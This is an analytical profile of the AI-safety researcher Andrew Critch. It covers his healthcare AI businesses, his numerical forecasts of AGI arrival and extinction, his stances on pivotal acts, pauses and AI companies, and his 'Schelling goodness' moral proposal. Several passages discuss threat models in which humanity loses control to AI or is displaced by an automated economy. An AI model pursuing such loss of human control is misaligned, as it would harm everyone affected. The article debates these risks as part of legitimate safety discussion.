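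Critch regretted taking "most of the period from 2012 to 2021" to realise that they should be working on for-profit businesses. That period ended at about the time Encultured was founded. In the 2022 posts, however, the business is mainly a way to test AI. Critch and Hay did write that players pay for what they enjoy, which would keep the company honest, but they didn't present the game as a way to steer the world economy. That larger ambition either came later or wasn't mentioned.

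Critch thought a loss of control was likely and would come sooner than industrial dehumanization, but gave several reasons for not working full-time with AI companies or governments. They still spent a day or a day and a half each week on the control problem, which many more people had taken up since 2012. Critch believed they had been good at seeing about five years ahead and should keep doing so, which in 2024 meant preparing for the decline of healthcare they expected in the 2030s. They also wanted to encourage ambitious young people to start companies, and would be glad to have helped some patients even if humanity went on to destroy itself.

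### What would keep the human economy alive?

Readers who replied to *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* questioned the weakest part of the plan. One asked how humans could sustain regulatory capture without economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that humans would have to keep some power, almost by definition. He thought healthcare was a good place to start because humans are its final customers.

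This is candid, but it doesn't explain how the customers will pay. A hospital company has a reason to lobby for its patients only while they, or a government acting for them, can pay. If machines do nearly all the work, that money has to come from shares, land or taxes on the machine economy, and people can keep those sources of income only if they already have enough political power. Strong healthcare companies might help people keep that power for longer, but they can't be its original source.

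The same reader doubted that industrial dehumanization would have time to happen. They argued that technology powerful enough to cause it would also let somebody kill everyone quickly, by accident or on purpose, even if AI systems obeyed their owners. Critch agreed that any extinction complete within ten years would most likely follow a loss of control, but said they were also counting slower extinctions that might take until 2050. This reply explains the difference in timing, but not why nobody would use an obedient AI to build a weapon that kills everyone during those extra years. Critch didn't respond to the reader's remark that success seemed to offer humans little more than the Earth as a "retirement home".

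Others asked whether any human industry could keep up with the machine economy. One wrote that machines can multiply far faster than people, so anything that serves only humans will soon be a tiny part of the economy and easy to ignore. Another expected industries run by AI to take all the resources, leaving none for healthcare even if humans still ran it. A third reader defended Critch, saying that AI might well run the hospitals too, and that whom an industry serves matters more than who runs it. That is a fair reading of Critch, but the machine economy could still outbid the hospitals for land and electricity. Critch did not reply to either objection.

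Critch also did not answer a commenter who challenged the idea that successionists would prevail. The commenter argued that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's wealth and power, so the harder task is to get them to agree that extinction is coming and on what to do about it. In that case, AI that helped people reason and settle disputes might do more good than AI in healthcare. Someone else wondered whether effective altruists neglect business because so many other people are already in it. Critch had often chosen work because others neglected it, but he never explained what one more company would add to healthcare, one of the largest industries in the world.

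A commenter's suggestion would have strengthened the plan. Laws already reserve certain tasks for qualified doctors, lawyers and auditors, and governments could extend this to more jobs and bar machines from qualifying. The commenter admitted that this would slow economic growth. Countries that refused to adopt such rules would gain an advantage, creating the same competitive pressure that Critch had described in 2021.

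The essay was fairly popular on LessWrong, with 188 points and 40 comments by 2026. A later reviewer there had rejected its theory of change when it came out and still did. The reviewer thought Critch had explained their own perspective well but had never made a full case, and doubted that the essay had persuaded anyone to take up the work for the right reasons. But the reviewer acknowledged that the danger might turn out to be real in five or ten years.

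### HealthcareAgents and theMultiplicity.ai

Encultured AI now does business as HealthcareAgents, according to *Andrew Critch*, a profile published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. When a commenter complained that the company's website was vague, Critch described what the company does for a patient. It gathers the patient's medical records in one place, researches a question about their health and helps them prepare questions for their doctor. Staff do this with AI tools that they build as they go. Afterwards the patient can delete their data or hire the company again.

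The service was still taking sign-ups for a waiting list in March 2026. Encultured AI's *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare* offers support to both groups, mostly in the United States. It also lists the half a dozen names the company was advertising under, including BayesMed, CureWith and HealWith. The company was probably still looking for its market, since it was trying out so many names.

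Critch's website lists theMultiplicity.ai alongside HealthcareAgents as part of the same full-time job. This chat service sends one question to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, then shows where their answers agree and differ. *theMultiplicity.ai*, its listing in G2's software directory, mentions commands for ranking options and making estimates, and a starter plan at $5 a month after a free trial. Comparing several models could be useful for medical research, but the service is for anyone, and Critch did not mention it in the 2024 essay. The service was active in February 2026, when Critch published *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* on its blog and LessWrong. That essay is about moral judgements that very different intelligent beings might agree on.

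There is very little evidence of how either service is doing. An automated directory lists about 3,000 visits a month for theMultiplicity.ai, but the entry seems to be mixed up with another product's. There are no public figures on HealthcareAgents' patients, revenue or medical results.

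## What has Critch forecast and advised, and how has it changed?

Critch chose healthcare because they expected that AGI would probably arrive before 2030 and that the industry would be in danger soon afterwards. They had been practising forecasting in private since 2010. In 2018, Raemon, a LessWrong writer, summarised several conversations with Critch in *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, an early public record of Critch's views.

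### Quit your job and study AI

In Raemon's paraphrase, Critch thought that "we may only have 10 years left" and expected some kind of serious change within that time. Neither statement came with a probability. The more detailed timeline in the post, with AGI plausible in ten years, quite possible in twenty and quite likely in thirty, is Raemon's own. Raemon admitted that an embarrassing share of it came from what smart people around them seemed to think.

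When Raemon asked for advice for donors, Critch answered that anyone with enough savings to live comfortably for three years should quit their job, study AI full-time, figure out what to do and do it. The studying might take six months to two years, and the extra savings would keep people from having to think about rent while they studied.

Critch's reason was a shortage of people who could take over whole projects. Critch had more to finish in the next six months than time allowed, and couldn't delegate much of it because few people understood both the technical theory and the politics between organisations. Donors could pay people to learn, but they would risk two or three years' salary on someone they couldn't easily judge, and the offer would attract people who only wanted the money. People who fund their own study at least end up better prepared for whatever AI does to their lives. For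 the same reason, Critch recommended paying for taxis, food delivery and assistants to free up time for thinking.

One critic objected that this would select people for their savings and their tolerance of working alone, and would ask them to take a personal risk for everyone else's benefit. Raemon replied that Critch meant the advice for a small group of people who might go on to run projects without supervision, not as a career path for the whole field.

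### The forecasts of 2023 and 2024

Critch gave numerical estimates of AI risk in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, and again in an October 2024 essay explaining their move to healthcare.

| | May 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of AGI | Within 10 years | 20% in 2025, 80% before the end of 2029 |
| Extinction from loss of control | 15–25% (previously 10–15%) | 35% |
| Extinction from many systems interacting | About 50% | A further 50% |
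| Human survival | About 20% | About 15% |
| Period covered | The next 50 years | The development of AI, with the last deaths by about 2050 |

In 2024, Critch estimated a 35% chance of extinction from loss of control and a 50% chance from a slower process, industrial dehumanization, which leaves a 15% chance of survival. Critch placed 80% of each risk in a particular period. For loss of control, that gives a 28% chance that something happens before 2030 that makes extinction inevitable, with everyone dead before 2040. For industrial dehumanization, it gives a 40% chance that people cede control during the 2030s and the last of them die in the 2040s. The two risks don't overlap, because Critch counts any extinction that begins with a loss of control under the first, even if automated industry causes the deaths.

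Between the two forecasts, Critch's estimate of the risk from AI rose from 65–75% to 85%, entirely because they raised their estimate for loss of control. They had already raised that estimate once, before May 2023, citing Microsoft's recent behaviour, but they did not explain the second increase. The probability of survival fell by only five points because the 2023 forecast had left 5–15% for deaths that neither route accounts for. The later forecast is more pessimistic than it looks because it gives a slightly higher probability of death over a period about half as long.

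Critch's unchanged 50% estimate implies a higher risk in 2024 than in 2023. In 2023, Critch gave humanity a 75–85% chance of getting past the danger of a single uncontrolled AI and a 50% overall risk of dying out afterwards, so humanity would still die out in 59–67% of the cases where it got past the first danger. In 2024, Critch put the chance of getting past the first danger at 65%, which raises that share to 77%. Either Critch had grown more pessimistic about the slower danger or they had left the round 50% figure alone when they changed the other estimate.

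Both forecasts depend on what governments do. In 2023, Critch thought humanity had less than a 10% chance of surviving the next 50 years without a major international effort to regulate AI. For the overall chance of survival to be 20%, the probability of an adequate effort must be at least 11%, even if that effort would guarantee survival. If it would give only a 50% chance of survival, its probability must be at least 25%, which is rather high for something Critch called unlikely. By 2024, Critch had a clearer idea of the regulation they wanted from governments. It would permit a wide range of uses for AI but strictly forbid fully automated AI research, in which machines could improve their successors faster than people could keep control.

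By Critch's estimates, slow extinction is more likely than extinction through loss of control, but loss of control still accounts for about two-fifths of the extinction risk. The notes to Doom Debates' *Andrew Critch vs. Liron Shapira*, a November 2024 interview, oversimplify this view when they say Critch expects humanity to escape a self-improving superintelligence and then die out slowly.

### How have the forecasts done?

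The date has passed for only one of these probabilities, the 20% chance of AGI in 2025. Critch gave it without saying what would count as AGI, and by 2026 people disagreed about whether AGI already existed. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, noted that serious people had dated its arrival to April 2025, December 2025 or February 2026, while others thought it was still a decade or more away.

If AGI means a system that can do nearly all human intellectual work, it did not arrive in 2025. The policy writer Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, met OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, rejected this in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, applied a Google DeepMind scale on which AI had reached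 "emerging" AGI but not the next level, "competent". In June 2026 Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, still described AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs as a future development.

This miss is very weak evidence about Critch's judgement. If a sceptic had put the chance at 5%, a year without AGI was 95% likely by the sceptic's estimate and 80% likely by Critch's, so the outcome favours the sceptic by about 1.2 to 1. It would take fourteen independent misses of this kind to reach ten to one. If AGI had arrived, the result would have favoured Critch by four to one. Ruling out 2025, with no other new information, only lowers Critch's 80% chance of AGI before the end of 2029 to 75%.

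Critch did not expect debate to change their mind about these dates. They cited years of AI research, more than a decade of forecasting, and a lot of practice at detecting hype. But the forecasting was private, so nobody else can count the misses, and people tend to remember their successes. Their public record is good but limited. In 2018, well before ChatGPT, they were urging people to rearrange their lives around AI, but their forecast of "serious changes of some sort" within ten years was so broad that it would have been hard to get wrong.

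Critch's other argument was that AGI could come about in many different ways, and that the chances add up. If the routes are independent, ten with a 15% chance each give an 80% chance that at least one succeeds. If they all depend on the same thing, such as computing power, the total could be as low as 15%. Alexander thinks a worldwide computing bottleneck around 2028 could slow progress more than he expects. Critch didn't list the routes in the essay, so readers can't tell how independent they are.

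### Pauses, OpenAI and Microsoft

Critch has mostly argued against desperate measures, despite giving humanity only a 15% or 20% chance of survival. In 2022 they wrote against "pivotal acts", decisive steps that one group could take to stop everybody else from building dangerous AI, such as using its own AI to disable the world's computer chips. Summarising the argument a year later, Critch said that powerful people and institutions usually make extinction more likely when they act on their own grand strategy, and do better by trying to work well as part of society.

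A supporter of pivotal acts could cite Critch's own forecasts, in which society probably fails to regulate AI and nearly everyone dies. Critch's position then holds only if unilateral action has even worse odds. That could well be true, since other countries might go to war to prevent such action, but the short summary doesn't support it well enough.

Critch was an early signatory of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", and favoured stopping work on superintelligence through collective bargaining among individuals, companies and states. They thought May 2023 was a bad time to protest against AI companies, which were starting to acknowledge the risk, but defended people's right to do so.

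In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Critch called themselves a fan of OpenAI on balance. Critch said its useful but visibly fallible products had given the public something concrete to discuss, its testimony to Congress had helped, and it had generally kept what Critch understood to be its promises. Critch thought people were attacking OpenAI more than other developers because its products and statements were easier to find fault with, and that other companies would learn from this to say less, leaving the public less informed about the danger.

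Critch was much harsher about Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Critch wanted regulators to ban Microsoft from deploying AI at scale and from training large models, with limits low enough to keep it out of AGI development. They also wanted more responsible investors to buy OpenAI back and Microsoft's worst-behaved AI products to be recalled. They refused to name the products, partly to avoid upsetting the products themselves.

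These two judgements are hard to reconcile. If fallible products help the public to understand AI, Microsoft's alarming ones presumably helped too. Critch may have thought that Microsoft's carelessness outweighed this benefit, but gave no example of that carelessness.

Critch also worried about how safety advocates treated their opponents. Critch had once found Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, thoughtful about AI safety, but saw many advocates being "incredibly rude" to him between about 2015 and 2020. Critch thought LeCun's later arguments were poor, and partly blamed this treatment. LeCun may instead have come to hold his views more firmly as the debate grew. Critch regretted not having spoken up, and called empathy between the two sides the most important neglected issue at the time.

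For similar reasons, they objected to dividing AI's harms into short-term and long-term. They wanted people who feared extinction to work with those addressing bias, unfairness and unemployment. A society that is falling apart can't agree on how to control AI, and Critch also considered extinction a short-term concern.

In June 2024, Critch addressed technical researchers in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, which argued against the "myth" that technical work can be safe in itself. He argued that whether a method for making AI more obedient helps humanity depends on who uses it and how their competitors react. ARCHES had made a similar point four years earlier. The post received 368 points, making it Critch's most popular on LessWrong between the end of 2022 and March 2026. Its advice is difficult to follow, because researchers can test a method in a laboratory but can only guess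 how an industry will respond to it.

### A morality that strangers could agree on

If humans and many AI systems are going to share a world, they need some rules in common. In *Andrew Critch on what AGI might look like in practice* (2025), an episode of The Existential Hope Podcast, Critch called the search for the "best" values to give AI a philosophical trap and suggested looking for basic agreement about good and bad behaviour instead. Two months later, in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, they proposed a way to find that agreement.

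The proposal builds on an observation by the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two people have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow, but the phone network fails before they choose a place or time. If each knows that the other is in the same position, both will probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because it is the most obvious choice. Critch argues that the guess is safer in a larger group, because people are more confident about what most of the others will do. More of them then make the trip, which raises everyone's confidence further.

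Critch then imagines putting a moral question to members of every kind of successful civilisation in the universe. They can't communicate, and all of them know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. For "Is stealing good or bad?", the argument is:

1. A civilisation's members and groups need stable control of resources in order to plan, and stealing upsets those plans.
2. It is hard to describe a civilisation that openly calls stealing good and still holds together.
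3. This difference is simple enough for very different minds to notice.
4. Each of them expects the others to notice it, so each answers "bad".

"Bad" here means only that stealing counts against a plan, and a civilisation can recognise the common answer without obeying it. Critch says that people who steal only from outsiders don't refute the argument, because groups can belong to a larger society just as people belong to groups. Critch uses the same method to conclude that it is good for humans and AIs to treat each other with respect, and bad to exclude either permanently from cooperation. An AI that kept to such norms would be easier for strangers to trust. In the comments, Critch added that these norms are probably easier to instil in AI than arbitrary ones. That would matter a great deal in practice, but Critch left the argument for another essay.

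The best objection came from Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written on decision theory. Dai pointed out that he constantly shuts down coding agents that have gone wrong and takes back their resources, and that the agents do the same to their own assistants. A civilisation of countless agents serving one superintelligence might work the same way. It might approve of taking resources without permission because asking wastes time, or never treat stealing as a moral question. On this view, the norm against stealing depends on human circumstances, in which people want different things and a thief can't easily create a loyal helper to use what they have stolen.

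Critch asked how often Dai really interfered with an agent, suggesting that something under constant control is better seen as part of a larger agent. Critch also said they had arrived at the concept of stealing through a mathematical theory of boundaries, not because humans care about it. Neither answer removes the difficulty. If the agents are parts of one large mind, the norm protects nothing inside that mind, and a world run by one large mind is among the outcomes Critch fears.

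Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked why he should act on such a norm when he already had a morality and no alien civilisations to coordinate with. Critch replied that the norm was one consideration among many, and that giving it some weight would make destructive conflict between humans and AIs less likely. Critch also said that outside observers might be watching Earth and might shut it down if its inhabitants behaved badly. The argument about conflict between humans and AIs is much stronger, but it doesn't depend on aliens.

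### Should people call each other enemies?

A week and a half after that essay, Critch applied the concern about conflict to the people warning about AI. In *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (2026), Critch argued that telling two groups they are enemies can help make it true. Groups that expect to have to destroy each other stop looking for agreements that would benefit both, and if the groups are armies or AI developers, the result could be catastrophic. People can encourage enmity this way without lying, so Critch asked them to consider how often, how forcefully and where they make such claims, even when they are sure the hatred is real.

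Their public example was a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, addressed to Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war. Yudkowsky wrote that the leaders of AI companies would discard Hegseth "like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch didn't believe the claim, and was struck by how few people had asked whether making it was wise. They suggested mild responses, such as telling the speaker that a remark seems more likely to escalate a conflict than to resolve it.

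Several commenters replied that hostility is often one-sided, and that a warning may help a group defend itself against another that already treats it as an enemy. Critch agreed that such warnings can be useful but said the post was not one, because Yudkowsky had been criticising both Hegseth and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and so was stirring up both sides. Another commenter read the post as a warning to political leaders in general, which would make it closer to the kind Critch considered useful.

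A more damaging reply concerned honesty. The commenter thought relations between Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had plainly gone beyond ordinary competition, but anyone following Critch's advice would have to consider not saying so publicly. Yet policymakers attend international summits, and researchers draw up plans, on the assumption that the heads of AI companies can work together about as well as other executives. If that assumption is false, they need someone to tell them. The negotiated pause Critch supported in 2023 would also depend on the heads of AI companies being able to work together.
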